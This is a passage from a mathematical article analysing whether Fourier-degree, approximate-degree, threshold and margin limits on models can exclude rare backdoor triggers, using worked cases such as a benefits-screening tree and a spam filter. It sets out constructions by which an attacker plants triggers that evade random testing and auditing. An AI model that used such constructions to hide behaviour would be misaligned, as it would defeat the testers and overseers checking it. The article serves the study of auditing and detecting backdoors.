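None of this carries over to models that return scores, because such a model can depend on every input bit even at degree 1. Rothvoss's lecture notes prove a weaker result for functions with values between −1 and 1: a function of degree d is within mean-square distance ε of one that depends on at most 2^(O(d))/ε² input bits, where O(d) stands for some constant times d. A rare trigger could lie in the part this approximation leaves out.

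### Learning the whole function

Every coefficient of a yes/no function of degree d is a whole multiple of 2^(1−d), so the nonzero coefficients can't be arbitrarily small. In the two-bit AND, for example, every coefficient is ½ or −½.

To prove this, we code True as 1 and False as 0 for both inputs and output. The function is then a polynomial, still of degree d, with whole-number coefficients, because each coefficient comes from adding and subtracting values of the function. To return to ±1 inputs, we replace each 0/1 bit with (1 − xᵢ)/2. A product of at most d bits then has a denominator of at most 2ᵈ, so every coefficient is a multiple of 2⁻ᵈ. Finally, we convert the output q to ±1 by replacing it with 1 − 2q, which doubles the coefficients and makes them multiples of 2^(1−d).

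A degree-d model therefore outputs True on a fraction of inputs that is a whole multiple of 2⁻ᵈ. It also has at most 4^(d−1) nonzero coefficients, because the square of each is at least 4^(1−d) and the squares add up to 1.

This spacing makes it possible to learn the function exactly. *Learning low-degree quantum objects* (2024) gives a procedure that uses ordinary random examples, as well as a quantum version. The learner estimates the coefficient of every product of at most d bits by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over the examples. Neighboring possible values are 2^(1−d) apart, so if every estimate is within 2⁻ᵈ of the true coefficient, rounding to the nearest possible value recovers it exactly. The procedure succeeds with probability 1 − δ using a number of examples proportional to 4ᵈ · d · log(n/δ). Any method needs at least on the order of 2ᵈ + log n examples.

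The number of examples needed grows slowly with n, but the running time grows much faster because there are roughly nᵈ/d! coefficients to estimate. O'Donnell gives the running time as nᵈ multiplied by a polynomial in n and 2ᵈ.

A learner who can choose the inputs can avoid most of this work. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm starts with all 2ⁿ possible terms in one group and repeatedly splits groups in half. It uses queries to estimate the Fourier weight in each half and discards any half with too little. The nonzero coefficients of a degree-d yes/no function all have size at least 2^(1−d), so the algorithm can set its cutoff low enough to keep every one of them and still never track more than 4ᵈ groups. The learner then estimates the coefficients that are left and rounds them. The running time is polynomial in n and 2ᵈ. O'Donnell gives the same form of bound for k-juntas and depth-k trees, with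 k in place of d.

Unlike the sampling test, learning a model exactly yields an explicit formula and needs no reference answers. But someone then has to inspect the formula, which can have up to 4^(d−1) terms.

Exact learning depends on yes/no outputs. For functions with values between −1 and 1, *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) showed that the number of random examples needed grows only with log n if the degree d and the accuracy are fixed. An earlier method needed about nᵈ⁻¹ log n examples. But the learned function is only an approximation, and a mean-square error of 0.001 could hide a change from +1 to −1 on one input in 4,000.

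### Example: a screening rule with 1,000 fields

Suppose a benefits office buys a rule that reads 1,000 yes/no fields from each application and decides whether a person should review it. The contract requires the rule to be a decision tree of depth at most 10. The office worries that the vendor has planted an exception to let certain applications skip review. In an unrestricted program, the exception could depend on all 1,000 fields and apply to only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random applications. In a tree of depth 10, it must apply to at least one in 1,024 if the office's own policy also fits in such a tree.

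If the vendor hands over the tree, the staff can read it. It has at most 1,024 leaves, each with at most ten conditions.

If the vendor only lets the office submit applications and see the answers, the office can run the sampling test by checking the answers to about 4,700 random applications against its written policy. If a staff member takes five minutes to work out the right answer to each, that is about 390 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. The policy must also give an answer for absurd applications, since some random ones will describe people who are both under 18 and retired.

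Without a written policy, the office would have to reconstruct the rule. The bound on relevant inputs doesn't help, because it allows a degree-10 function to use over 4,000 fields and there are only 1,000. It would help at degree 7, where the limit is 448. Learning the rule from random examples is also infeasible. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 124 million examples would be enough for 99% confidence, but the office would have to estimate about 2.7 × 10²³ coefficients.

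The office could estimate influences first. Each relevant field has influence at least 1/512, so about 5,900 random applications, each resubmitted 1,000 times with a different field flipped each time, would find all the relevant fields with 99% probability. This takes about 5.9 million queries. If only ten fields matter, another 1,024 queries give the complete rule. If 40 matter, the office would still have to estimate about 1.2 billion coefficients from random examples, which takes a lot of computation but is possible.

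All these figures assume the vendor kept to depth 10. If one branch of the tree is thirty questions long without the office knowing, a change at the end of that branch affects about one random application in a billion. The sampling test would catch it with a probability of about four in a million. The office therefore can't confirm the depth by testing the answers and would have to check the code.

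## Is it enough for a model to be approximately low-degree?

A model that is close to a low-degree polynomial only on average over random inputs has no protection against rare triggers, because changing its outputs on very few inputs hardly changes the average error. Being close on every input gives some protection, but far less than being exactly low-degree.

### Closeness on average

A penalty on high-degree weight favors models that are close to low-degree polynomials on average. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) shows that a function is ε-concentrated up to degree d exactly when some polynomial of degree at most d is within mean-square distance ε of it. The best such polynomial is the function's Fourier expansion without the terms above degree d. By Parseval's identity, its mean-square error is the weight of the missing terms, and changing any of the remaining coefficients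 increases the error.

Suppose an attacker takes a model with outputs ±1 and flips its answer on a set of inputs with probability α. As with the spam filter, the mean-square change is 4α. Root-mean-square size obeys the triangle inequality, like the length of a vector. If the original model had weight ε above degree d, the altered model therefore has weight at most

(√ε + 2√α)².

O'Donnell sets a slightly looser bound, 2(ε + 4α), as an exercise. If 1% of a model's weight is above degree 5 and the attacker flips one answer in a million, the tighter bound limits the high-degree weight to 1.04%. If he flips one in a billion, the limit is 1.0013%. Neither bound depends on the trigger's degree, so the limit for a trigger that checks the parity of a thousand bits is the same as for any other trigger of the same probability.

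A stricter limit on the weight doesn't solve the problem. If the clean model has no high-degree weight, a limit of ε allows every trigger that fires on a fraction α ≤ ε/4 of inputs. For ε = 1%, that is up to one input in 400. Any trigger the limit excludes is more common than that, and about 1,840 random tests would find it with 99% probability even without the limit.

### Functions known to have little high-degree weight

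Theorists have proved that many natural classes of functions are concentrated at low degree. None of these results rules out a rare trigger, and the proofs show why.

A yes/no decision tree with s leaves is ε-concentrated up to degree log₂(s/ε), rounded up, however deep it is. To prove this, we cut every path at that depth and replace the subtree below each cut with its average answer. A random input reaches each cut with probability at most ε/s, and there are at most s cuts, so the change affects at most a fraction ε of inputs. The mean-square error on those inputs is at most 1. The shortened tree has low degree, so the original is close to a low-degree polynomial.

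Suppose the vendor of the benefits office's screening rule takes a tree of depth 10 with 1,024 leaves and extends one leaf with a chain of twenty more questions. The new tree has 1,044 leaves, and an exception at the end of the chain applies to about one random application in a billion. For both trees, the theorem shows that at most 1% of the weight is above degree 17. Its proof cuts off the branch that contains the exception.

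A limit on total influence fails in a similar way. Total influence equals the sum of |S| · f̂(S)² over all sets S. A function with total influence I is ε-concentrated up to degree I/ε, because a weight above ε on higher-degree terms would by itself contribute more than I. But a trigger of probability α changes the influence of each bit by at most 2α, so it changes the total influence of a function on n bits by at most 2αn. For a model with 1,000 input bits and a one-in-a-million trigger, the change is at most 0.002.

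The best-known result is about constant-depth circuits. These consist of a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, each of which can read any number of inputs, and the circuit can also use the negation of any input bit. A list of rules of the form "flag the message if all of these conditions hold" is a circuit with two layers. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that a circuit with s gates and h layers is ε-concentrated up to a degree that grows only as a power of log(s/ε). O'Donnell's version of the proof has four steps:

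1. Delete every bottom-layer gate that reads at least log₂(s/ε) bits. An AND this wide is True on at most a fraction ε/s of inputs, and an OR this wide is False equally rarely, so replacing all of them with constants changes the circuit's answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
2. Fix most of the input bits at random. By a theorem of Håstad's, the switching lemma, an OR of narrow ANDs then very probably shrinks to a shallow decision tree, which can also be written as an AND of narrow ORs.
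3. This puts two layers of AND gates next to each other. Merge them, which removes a layer, and repeat until the whole circuit is a shallow decision tree.
4. A high-degree term of the original circuit would probably still have fairly high degree after most bits were fixed. The shallow tree has no such terms, so the original circuit must have little weight on them.

The first step deletes gates of the kind that would implement a rare trigger. An AND of twenty bits is a single gate, so adding it to a thousand-gate circuit barely increases the circuit's size.

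Later work has lowered the degree but has not removed this limitation. Tal (2017), in *Tight Bounds on The Fourier Spectrum of AC0*, reduced the degree to a constant times (log s)^(h−1) · log(1/ε) and showed that only the constant can be improved. (AC0 is the usual name for constant-depth circuits of moderate size.) For three layers, a million gates and ε = 1%, the older bound, as stated explicitly in *On (not) computing the Mobius function using bounded depth circuits* (2011), gives a degree of about 168 million, while Tal's gives about 2,600 times an unspecified constant. *Criticality of AC0 formulae* (2022) proves a similar bound, with log s divided by the depth, for circuits in which each gate feeds only one other gate. *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (2026) notes that Tal's bound immediately yields a polynomial with small mean-square error, but such a polynomial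 can still be completely wrong about a rare trigger.

Linial, Mansour and Nisan used Fourier concentration to learn circuits from random examples. Their method estimates the low-degree coefficients, as before, and uses the sign of the resulting polynomial as a copy of the circuit. Bun shows that this copy disagrees with the original on at most about a fraction 2ε of inputs. Even with a small ε, it can be hard to find a rare trigger by comparing a model with its learned copy. If the copy disagrees with the model on 2% of inputs and the trigger fires on one input in a million, at most one disagreement in 20,000 comes from the trigger.

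### Close to a junta

A k-junta is easy to audit when k is small, so it would help if every concentrated model were close to such a junta. Friedgut proved that a yes/no function with total influence I agrees, on all but a fraction ε of inputs, with some junta that depends on at most exp(O(I/ε)) bits, however many bits the function reads.

O'Donnell's proof builds the junta from the bits whose influence is above a cutoff. For a function with total influence I that is ε-concentrated up to degree k, the cutoff is (ε²/I²) · 9⁻ᵏ. If a model has total influence 2 and at most 10% of its weight above degree 3, the cutoff is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose an attacker adds a twenty-bit trigger on bits that the model otherwise ignores. Each of those bits has influence of at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the junta leaves out all twenty, even though the theorem allows it to depend on as many as 583,200 bits.

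Kindler and Safra proved a more precise result. In the form given in *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (Dinur, Filmus and Harsha, 2024), the theorem is that if a yes/no function f has weight at most ε above degree d, then f agrees with some yes/no function g of degree at most d on all but an O(ε) fraction of inputs. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor had already proved the case d = 1, where g is a constant, a single input bit or the negation of one. For any d, g depends on at most about 4.4 · 2ᵈ input bits, by the bound for functions of exactly low degree.

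Conversely, if f differs from such a g on a fraction δ of inputs, then f − g has mean square 4δ, so f has weight at most 4δ above degree d. High-degree weight therefore measures, up to a constant factor, how often a model disagrees with the nearest yes/no model of exactly low degree. Limiting this weight puts an upper limit on how common the disagreements are, but safety against rare triggers requires a lower limit. A tester could find g, read its whole truth table and see nothing wrong, yet f could still have a trigger in the O(ε) fraction of inputs where f and g differ.

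When ε is small enough, that fraction can't be much larger than ε. Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, show that f is then within barely more than ε of a junta. How small ε must be depends on the degree, and the conclusion can fail for larger ε. For example, the majority function stays concentrated at low degree however many bits it reads, but according to O'Donnell, no junta on a vanishing share of those bits agrees with it even 90% of the time.

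### Four ways to measure a trigger

High-degree weight and total influence both miss rare triggers, but they can be detected by the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients or by the spectral norm, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

To compare them, take a model that always returns +1 and change its output to −1 when k chosen bits match a pattern. The new function is 1 − 2T, where T is the trigger in 0/1 form. Its constant coefficient is 1 − 2^(1−k), and the other 2ᵏ − 1 coefficients all have absolute value 2^(1−k). The spectral norm is therefore

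1 − 2^(1−k) + (2ᵏ − 1) · 2^(1−k) = 3 − 4 · 2⁻ᵏ.

The limit of 3 also appears as a step in a proof in *Hardness Amplification and the Approximate Degree of Constant-Depth Circuits* (2013). Each of the k bits has influence 2^(1−k), so the total influence is k · 2^(1−k). The weight above any degree is at most 4 · 2⁻ᵏ.

| Bits in the trigger | High-degree weight (at most) | Total influence | Spectral norm | Nonzero coefficients |
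|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0039 | 0.020 | 2.996 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.000 | 1.05 million |
| 40 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹² | 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.000 | 1.1 trillion |

As the trigger becomes rarer, the first two measures shrink towards zero, but the spectral norm does not. The 2ᵏ coefficients of size 2^(1−k) add up to 2 for every k, while the sum of their squares becomes tiny as k grows.

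The same is true of triggers that are not ANDs. Every product of bits is ±1, so a function's largest absolute value can't exceed its spectral norm. Flipping a yes/no answer on even one input changes the output there by 2, so the change has spectral norm at least 2. If the model is otherwise constant, any trigger with probability α ≤ ½ makes its spectral norm at least 3 − 4α. Capping the spectral norm at 2.9 would therefore exclude every trigger rarer than one in 40.

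Few useful functions would satisfy such a cap. Consider a screening rule that selects an application for review if both fields are True in any of ten separate pairs. In 0/1 form, the statement "no pair has both fields True" is a product of ten factors, each with spectral norm 3/2, so its norm is (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58. Converting the rule to ±1 outputs roughly doubles this, to about 116. Suppose an attacker chooses a twenty-field pattern in which one field of each pair is False and ten unrelated fields are True. The original rule never selects an application that matches this pattern. If the attacker alters the rule to select every matching application, the change in output is twice an AND and has spectral norm 2, so the altered rule has a norm of at most 118.

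To exclude this trigger, the developer would need to know the norm of the intended function to within 2, which is unlikely if he is training a model because he can't write the function down. This margin also shrinks relative to the norm as the task becomes more complex. O'Donnell shows that for a rule like this one with n/2 pairs, the norm grows in proportion to (3/2)^(n/2), and that the norm of a yes/no function on n bits can be as high as 2^(n/2).

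Green and Sanders proved that any 0/1 function with spectral norm at most s can be written by adding and subtracting functions that each equal 1 exactly when certain parities all hold. The number of these functions is bounded in terms of s alone, but each can depend on any number of parities, so it can equal 1 on an arbitrarily small fraction of inputs.

A cap on the number of nonzero coefficients does give a guarantee, through the uncertainty principle. All 4¹⁰ coefficients of the ten-pair rule, about 1.05 million, are nonzero. If the intended model and the actual one each have at most that many nonzero coefficients, they are either identical or differ on at least 1 in 2.1 million inputs. But this is a weak guarantee for such a simple rule, and it requires the other coefficients to be exactly zero. If they were only small, their combined weight could again hide a trigger.

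### Closeness on every input

Average error barely reflects rare inputs, so a natural remedy is to require a small error on every input. For a function with outputs 0 and 1, the usual standard is approximate degree, the lowest degree of any polynomial that stays within 1/3 of the function on every input.

This standard is much looser than it sounds. For example, the AND of three bits has degree 3 but approximate degree 1. If j is the number of True bits, the degree-1 polynomial (j − 1)/3 takes the values −1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The AND is 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the error is never above 1/3.

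For larger ANDs, Nisan and Szegedy used Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and rise steeply just outside it. For the twenty-bit trigger, let j be the number of bits that match the pattern, set t = 2j/19 − 1, and take

p = (4t³ − 3t)/3.

The numerator is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 3. When j is between 0 and 19, t is between −1 and 1, so p is between −1/3 and 1/3. When all twenty bits match, p is about 0.695, which is within 1/3 of 1. A trigger of exact degree 20 therefore has approximate degree at most 3. In general, a degree proportional to √k is enough to approximate the AND of k bits.

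Nisan and Szegedy also proved that a polynomial of much lower degree cannot be within 1/3 of the AND of k bits on every input.

First, we reduce p to a polynomial in one variable by averaging it over all orderings of the k bits, a method from Minsky and Papert called symmetrization. The average is a polynomial q(i) of degree at most d, where i is the number of bits that fail to match. For example, in 0/1 coding, if i of the k bits are 1, the average of a product of two bits is i(i − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which has degree 2 in i.

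Second, q(0) is at least 2/3, because the AND is 1 when there are no mismatches, and q(1) is at most 1/3, because the AND is 0 when there is one. So q has a slope of at least 1/3 in absolute value somewhere between 0 and 1. At every whole number from 0 to k, q lies between −1/3 and 4/3.

Third, apply Markov's inequality, which says that a polynomial of low degree can't be steep if it stays within a narrow band over a long interval. If a polynomial of degree d stays within a band of height H over an interval of length L, its slope is at most d²H/L. The interval here has length k. The band takes a little more care, since the limits on q apply only at whole numbers. Let c be the steepest slope of q between 0 and k. Every point in the interval is within ½ of a whole number, so q can go beyond its limits by at most c/2 at either end, and H is at most 5/3 + c. Markov's inequality then gives c ≤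 d²(5/3 + c)/k, or

d² ≥ k · c/(c + 5/3).

The right-hand side increases with c, and c is at least 1/3, so d² is at least k/6. A polynomial of degree d can therefore approximate the AND of at most 6d² bits.

The proof uses only the fact that the AND has an input where flipping any one of k bits changes the answer. So for any 0/1 function of approximate degree d, each input has at most 6d² bits that change the answer when flipped individually.

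This limits how rare a trigger of any form can be. Suppose the intended model always returns 0, and the actual model returns 1 on some nonempty set of inputs. Call two strings neighbors if they differ in one bit. Each string in the set has at most s = 6d² neighbors outside it, and any nonempty set with this property contains at least a fraction 2⁻ˢ of all strings. The proof is by induction on the string length n. If the set has only one member, all n of its neighbors are outside, so s is at least n, and the set's share, 2⁻ⁿ, is at least 2⁻ˢ. Otherwise, choose a bit on which two members differ and split all the strings into two halves by that bit. Each half contains part of the set, and each member still has at most s outside neighbors within its half. By the induction hypothesis, the set fills at least a fraction 2⁻ˢ of each half, and therefore of all strings.

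The same argument works when the intended model is not constant, as long as it also has approximate degree at most d. The argument then applies to the set of inputs where the two models disagree. Flipping a bit can take a string out of this set only if it changes one model's answer, and at most 12d² of the string's bits can do that. So if the models disagree at all, they disagree on at least a 2^(−12d²) fraction of inputs.

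The table compares exact and approximate degree when the intended model is constant. The third column gives triggers that definitely fit, using Chebyshev polynomials as above, and the last column gives the limit from the proof.

| Degree d | Rarest trigger with exact degree d | AND with approximate degree at most d | No trigger rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻¹ | 2⁻³ | 2⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 2⁻² | 2⁻⁹ | 2⁻²⁴ |
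| 3 | 2⁻³ | 2⁻²¹ | 2⁻⁵⁴ |
| 5 | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁵⁸ | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²³¹ | 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ |

A developer would also have to establish that the error is small on every input, and random tests can't show this because the inputs with large errors could be as rare as any trigger. Even if the developer could establish it, the guarantee would be useful only at the very lowest degrees. For a model of exact degree 3, 37 random tests find any trigger with 99% probability. For a model of approximate degree 3, a tester needs at least 9.7 million tests, because such a model can contain a 21-bit trigger. Ruling out every trigger that the proof doesn't exclude would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ tests, or 2.6 million years at 1,000 tests per second.

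## Does the guarantee survive a final decision step and realistic inputs?

The guarantee for models of exactly low degree fails when a threshold turns their scores into decisions, and it weakens or disappears when the test inputs are not uniformly random bits. A model that computes a degree-1 score and reports only whether it is positive can contain an arbitrarily rare trigger. If some combinations of input bits never occur in testing, even a degree-1 model without a threshold can misbehave in a way that no test will reveal.

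### Taking the sign of a score

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a cutoff. A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then picks the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, favoring high scores. The simplest mathematical model of this final step is a polynomial threshold function, a yes/no function given by the sign of a polynomial. Its threshold degree is the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign matches the function's answer on every input.

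Suppose a trigger holds when k bits xᵢ, each ±1, match a pattern a₁, …, a_k. The sum s of the products aᵢxᵢ is k when every bit matches, and each mismatch lowers it by 2. The score s − (k − 1) is therefore 1 on triggered inputs and at most −1 on all others. This score has degree 1, but its sign computes the AND of k bits. With k = 20, the score is positive on about one random input in a million, and with k = 1,000, on one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

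This does not contradict the Schwartz lemma, which limits how often a low-degree polynomial can be zero. This score is never zero, and the lemma does not limit how often it is positive.

Sampling the answer instead of taking the sign of the score makes little difference. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference between their scores. If z is ten times the score above, the model picks the first answer with probability 99.995% on triggered inputs and at most 0.005% on others.

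A trigger can also consist of many unrelated patterns. In *Extremal properties of polynomial threshold functions*, O'Donnell and Servedio showed that a polynomial threshold function can single out any set of m input strings, where m is at most half the number of possible strings, with degree at most ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 (the brackets mean rounding down). For example, an attacker who wants 1,000 unrelated secret strings to act as triggers needs degree at most 10.

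Their construction starts with a decision tree that sends each of the m strings to a different leaf. Each leaf gets a degree-1 score, like the one above, that is positive only for its own string. They then rewrite the tree as a list of rules, each of which checks at most log₂ m bits before applying one of these scores. The final polynomial adds up the rules with steeply decreasing weights, so the first rule that applies determines the sign.

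Some sets of m strings need this degree, so the bound can't be improved in general. Making a trigger rarer raises the lower bound on its exact degree but lowers the upper bound on its threshold degree. If it fires on m of the 2ⁿ inputs, its exact degree is at least n − log₂ m and its threshold degree is at most log₂ m + 1.

A limit on threshold degree still excludes most functions. Earlier counting arguments had shown that almost every yes/no function on n bits has threshold degree at least about n/2, and O'Donnell and Servedio proved that almost every one has threshold degree at most slightly above n/2. The parity of n bits has threshold degree n. The limit therefore rules out behavior like parity, which a few tests would reveal, but allows triggers too rare for practical testing to find.

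### Adding a trigger to an existing model

In these examples, the model gives the same answer on every input outside the trigger. An attacker can also add a trigger to a model that does useful work, at the cost of one extra degree. Let g be the score of the original spam filter, which lets a message through when g is positive. Let i be the number of trigger bits that do not match the pattern. This is a polynomial of degree 1, because each bit contributes (1 − aᵢxᵢ)/2. The attacker replaces the score with

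h = i · g + c,

where c is positive but smaller than the smallest absolute value of g. If at least one bit fails to match, i · g is at least as large in absolute value as g, so adding c can't change its sign and the filter decides as before. If every bit matches, i is zero and the score is c, so the message gets through. This works for a pattern of any length.

A tester who sees the scores could notice that h differs from g on most inputs. But this difference is not evidence of a trigger, because many different scores lead to the same decisions and retraining a model slightly changes nearly all its scores. A tester who compares only decisions will find a difference as rarely as with an unrestricted model.

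Polynomial threshold functions of low degree are stable on average. *Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Harsha, Klivans and Meka, 2014) proves that if each bit of a random input flips with probability δ, the output of a degree-d threshold function changes with probability at most 2^(O(d)) · δ^(1/(4d+6)). But a trigger of probability α can change this probability by at most 2α, so the bound has the same weakness as other limits on average behavior.

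Their proof also shows where the guarantee fails to exclude rare triggers. After a small set of input bits is fixed at random, often either no single remaining bit has a large influence on the polynomial, or the polynomial's sign is nearly always the same. The second case needs little further work, because a nearly constant function rarely changes its answer. A model that is constant except for a rare trigger belongs to this second case.

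### What the spread of a score guarantees

Low-degree polynomials are anti-concentrated, which means that their values can't almost all lie very close to the mean. This seems to rule out rare behavior. O'Donnell shows that a non-constant polynomial of degree d with standard deviation σ is more than σ/2 away from its mean on at least a fraction 9^(1−d)/16 of uniformly random inputs. This fraction is one in 16 for degree 1, one in 144 for degree 2 and about one in 105,000 for degree 5.

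The proof uses the Bonami lemma, which bounds the average of f⁴ by 9ᵈ times the square of the average of f², for any f of degree at most d. Let Z be the squared distance of the score from its mean, divided by σ². The average of Z is 1, and by the lemma the average of Z² is at most 9ᵈ. Inputs with Z ≤ ¼ contribute at most ¼ to the average of Z, so inputs with Z > ¼ contribute at least ¾. If p is the probability that Z > ¼, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this second contribution to at most √(9ᵈp). Therefore p is at least (¾)²/9ᵈ = 9^(1−d)/16.

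The result applies at the scale of the standard deviation, but a trigger can use values much farther from the mean. The sum of 1,000 random bits has a standard deviation of about 31.6, so at least one input in 16 gives a sum more than 15.8 from zero. The cutoff for the 1,000-bit trigger is 999, nearly 32 standard deviations above the mean. O'Donnell uses a sum of n random bits as an example of a well-behaved random quantity that takes its most extreme value with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

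A one-sided bound is more useful for thresholds. A nonconstant polynomial of degree d exceeds its mean on at least a fraction e^(−2d)/4 of inputs, which is 3.4% for degree 1 and 0.46% for degree 2. So if the cutoff is exactly the mean score, neither answer can be very rare. This rules out very rare wrong answers in a model that should always give the same answer, such as a controller that must never open a certain valve. It doesn't rule them out in a spam filter that correctly lets through half of all messages, because the messages let through by a trigger could be a tiny share of all those let through.

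A tail bound also limits how often extreme scores occur. In O'Donnell's version, for t of at least (2e)^(d/2), a degree-d score is at least t times its root-mean-square size on at most a fraction exp(−(d/2e) · t^(2/d)) of inputs. But this shows only that extreme scores are rare. Excluding rare triggers would require showing that extreme scores either are common or never occur.

De and colleagues' test for missing inputs also relies on anti-concentration. It needs on the order of n^(d/2)/ε² samples to detect that a threshold function of degree d has removed at least a fraction ε of inputs, and they note that detection can be arbitrarily hard without a minimum on that fraction. For a trigger that removes one message in a million, 1/ε² is a trillion, far more than the 4.6 million inputs that direct testing needs.

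### A margin restores a limit

The degree-1 trigger relies on a very small margin. For k = 1,000, the score ranges from −1,999 to 1, so the gap between triggered inputs and their nearest neighbors is a thousandth of the range. If every score must be far from zero relative to the largest possible magnitude, the number of bits a trigger can check is again limited.

Suppose the scores have absolute value between γ and 1, and the model outputs yes if and only if k given bits all match a pattern. As with approximate degree, we average the score over all orderings of the k matches and mismatches to get a polynomial q(i) of degree at most d, where i is the number of mismatches. Then q(0) is at least γ and q(1) is at most −γ, so q has a slope of at least 2γ in absolute value somewhere between 0 and 1.

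The proof for approximate degree used a special case of a theorem that Nisan and Szegedy credit to Ehlich and Zeller and to Rivlin and Cheney. In general, if q stays within a band of height H at the whole numbers from 0 to k, and its slope is at least c in absolute value somewhere in between, then

d² ≥ ck/(c + H).

Here c is 2γ and H is 2, so d² is at least kγ/(1 + γ), or

k ≤ d²(1 + γ)/γ.

A margin of γ = 1/5 gives the earlier limit of 6d² for approximate degree. The limits match because shifting and rescaling a polynomial within 1/3 of a 0/1-valued function turns it into a score with exactly this margin.

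The limit is within about a factor of two of the truth when γ is small. To see this, let j be the number of matching bits, set t = 2j/(k − 1) − 1, and use the score

((1 − γ) · T_d(t) − (1 + γ))/2,

where T_d is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d. When at least one bit fails to match, t is between −1 and 1, and the score is between −1 and −γ. When all k bits match, t is 1 + 2/(k − 1). Beyond 1, the slope of T_d is at least d², so the score is at least γ as long as k is at most 1 + d²(1 − γ)/(2γ). The table compares the triggers that fit with the proven limit.

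| Degree d | Bits that fit, γ = 0.1 | Limit, γ = 0.1 | Bits that fit, γ = 0.01 | Limit, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 50 | 101 |
| 2 | 19 | 44 | 199 | 404 |
| 3 | 41 | 99 | 446 | 909 |
| 5 | 113 | 275 | 1,238 | 2,525 |
| 10 | 451 | 1,100 | 4,951 | 10,100 |

With a margin of 10%, a degree-1 model that should always say no can't contain a trigger pattern of more than 11 bits, and about 9,400 random tests would find any pattern it can contain with 99% probability. With a margin of 1%, even a degree-1 model can contain a 50-bit trigger pattern, which random testing can't realistically find. The counting argument for approximate degree extends this to triggers of any form. For a model of degree d with margin γ, every trigger has probability at least 2^(−d²(1+γ)/γ) if the intended answer is constant. If the intended answer also varies and both models satisfy the same margin, the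 lower bound is the square of this.

Enforcing a margin on every input is hard. The limit depends on the ratio of the smallest score to the largest, and both could occur on inputs as rare as any trigger. For the sum of 1,000 bits, each ±1, a typical test input gives a magnitude of about 32, but the maximum is 1,000.

Clipping the scores to the range from −1 to 1 does not help, because the clipped score no longer has low degree. Clipping the 1,000-bit trigger's score makes it 1 on triggered inputs and −1 on all others. This is the largest possible margin, and the trigger is as rare as before.

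The model could instead refuse to answer whenever the score is below γ in absolute value. But this doesn't restore the limit either, because the inputs it refuses can lie between the triggered inputs and the ordinary ones. Suppose the score is −0.2 + 0.8s/1,000, where s is the sum of 1,000 bits, and γ is 0.1. The model then refuses about one random input in 26,000 and outputs yes on fewer than one in 10³⁰. The refusals might alert a tester that something is wrong, but they don't show what the model does when it outputs yes.

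### Bits that favor one value

The other condition concerns the inputs. Suppose the bits are still independent, but one value can be more common than the other, and each value has probability at least λ. Nisan and Szegedy's induction works almost unchanged. Each factor such as xₙ − 1 is now nonzero with probability at least λ instead of 1/2, so a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero with probability at least λᵈ. An AND that requires d bits to take their rarer value, each with probability λ, is true with probability exactly λᵈ.

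Suppose some fields in the benefits office's screening rule are True for only 1% of applicants. An exception that requires three such fields to be True applies to one application in a million, although its degree is only 3. For a tree of depth 10, the lower limit on how often an exception can apply falls from one in 1,024 to one in 10²⁰.

The office can avoid this by testing with uniformly random applications instead of realistic ones, because the limit depends only on the distribution of the test inputs. But an honest vendor who trained the rule on real applications would have had little reason to make it handle absurd ones correctly, so the office could find thousands of harmless errors.

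Other results for uniform bits weaken in the same way. O'Donnell shows that when inputs are independent and have two or more possible values, each with probability at least λ, a nonconstant polynomial of degree d exceeds its mean with probability at least (λ/15)ᵈ. The margin bound still limits how many bits a pattern can include, because its proof doesn't depend on the distribution. But the probability of a k-bit pattern can be as low as λᵏ, instead of 2⁻ᵏ for uniform bits.

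### Text coded as tokens

A natural way to model text is to treat each position in a message as one input whose value is a token. A term's degree is then the number of positions it combines. A term that checks whether one position contains a particular token has degree 1, however large the vocabulary is.

Suppose a trigger requires one token at position 5 and another at position 9. If each token has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ and the positions are independent, this degree-2 trigger has probability 10⁻¹⁰. A tester would need about 46 billion messages to find it with 99% probability, which would take nearly a year and a half at 1,000 tests per second, whereas 17 tests are enough for degree 2 with uniform bits.

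The trigger's rarity depends heavily on the fixed positions. If the two tokens can appear anywhere in a 1,000-token message, each has about a 1% chance of appearing, and the trigger's probability rises to about one in 10,000. An attacker who wants a rare trigger would therefore fix the positions or choose rarer tokens.

A developer could write each token as a string of bits instead. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 17 bits per token, so checking for one particular token has degree 17 and checking for two has degree 34. In this coding, a model of degree 10 can't contain the two-token trigger, but it also can't recognize any single token exactly. A degree limit therefore has little meaning until the developer specifies how to code the input.

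### Inputs that never occur in testing

The positions in real text are not independent, and neither are the fields in a real application. Strong correlations can remove the lower limit. For example, if two bits x₁ and x₂ agree in every test, the polynomial (x₁ − x₂)/2 is zero on every test, but it is 1 or −1 whenever the bits disagree. No number of these tests can distinguish a model that returns x₁ from one that returns x₂, even though both have degree 1 and yes/no outputs.

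The table shows how low the probability of a disagreement can be when the two models compared both have degree at most d.

| Distribution of the test inputs | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform bits | 1 in 4 | 1 in 32 |
| Independent bits, rarer value at least 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
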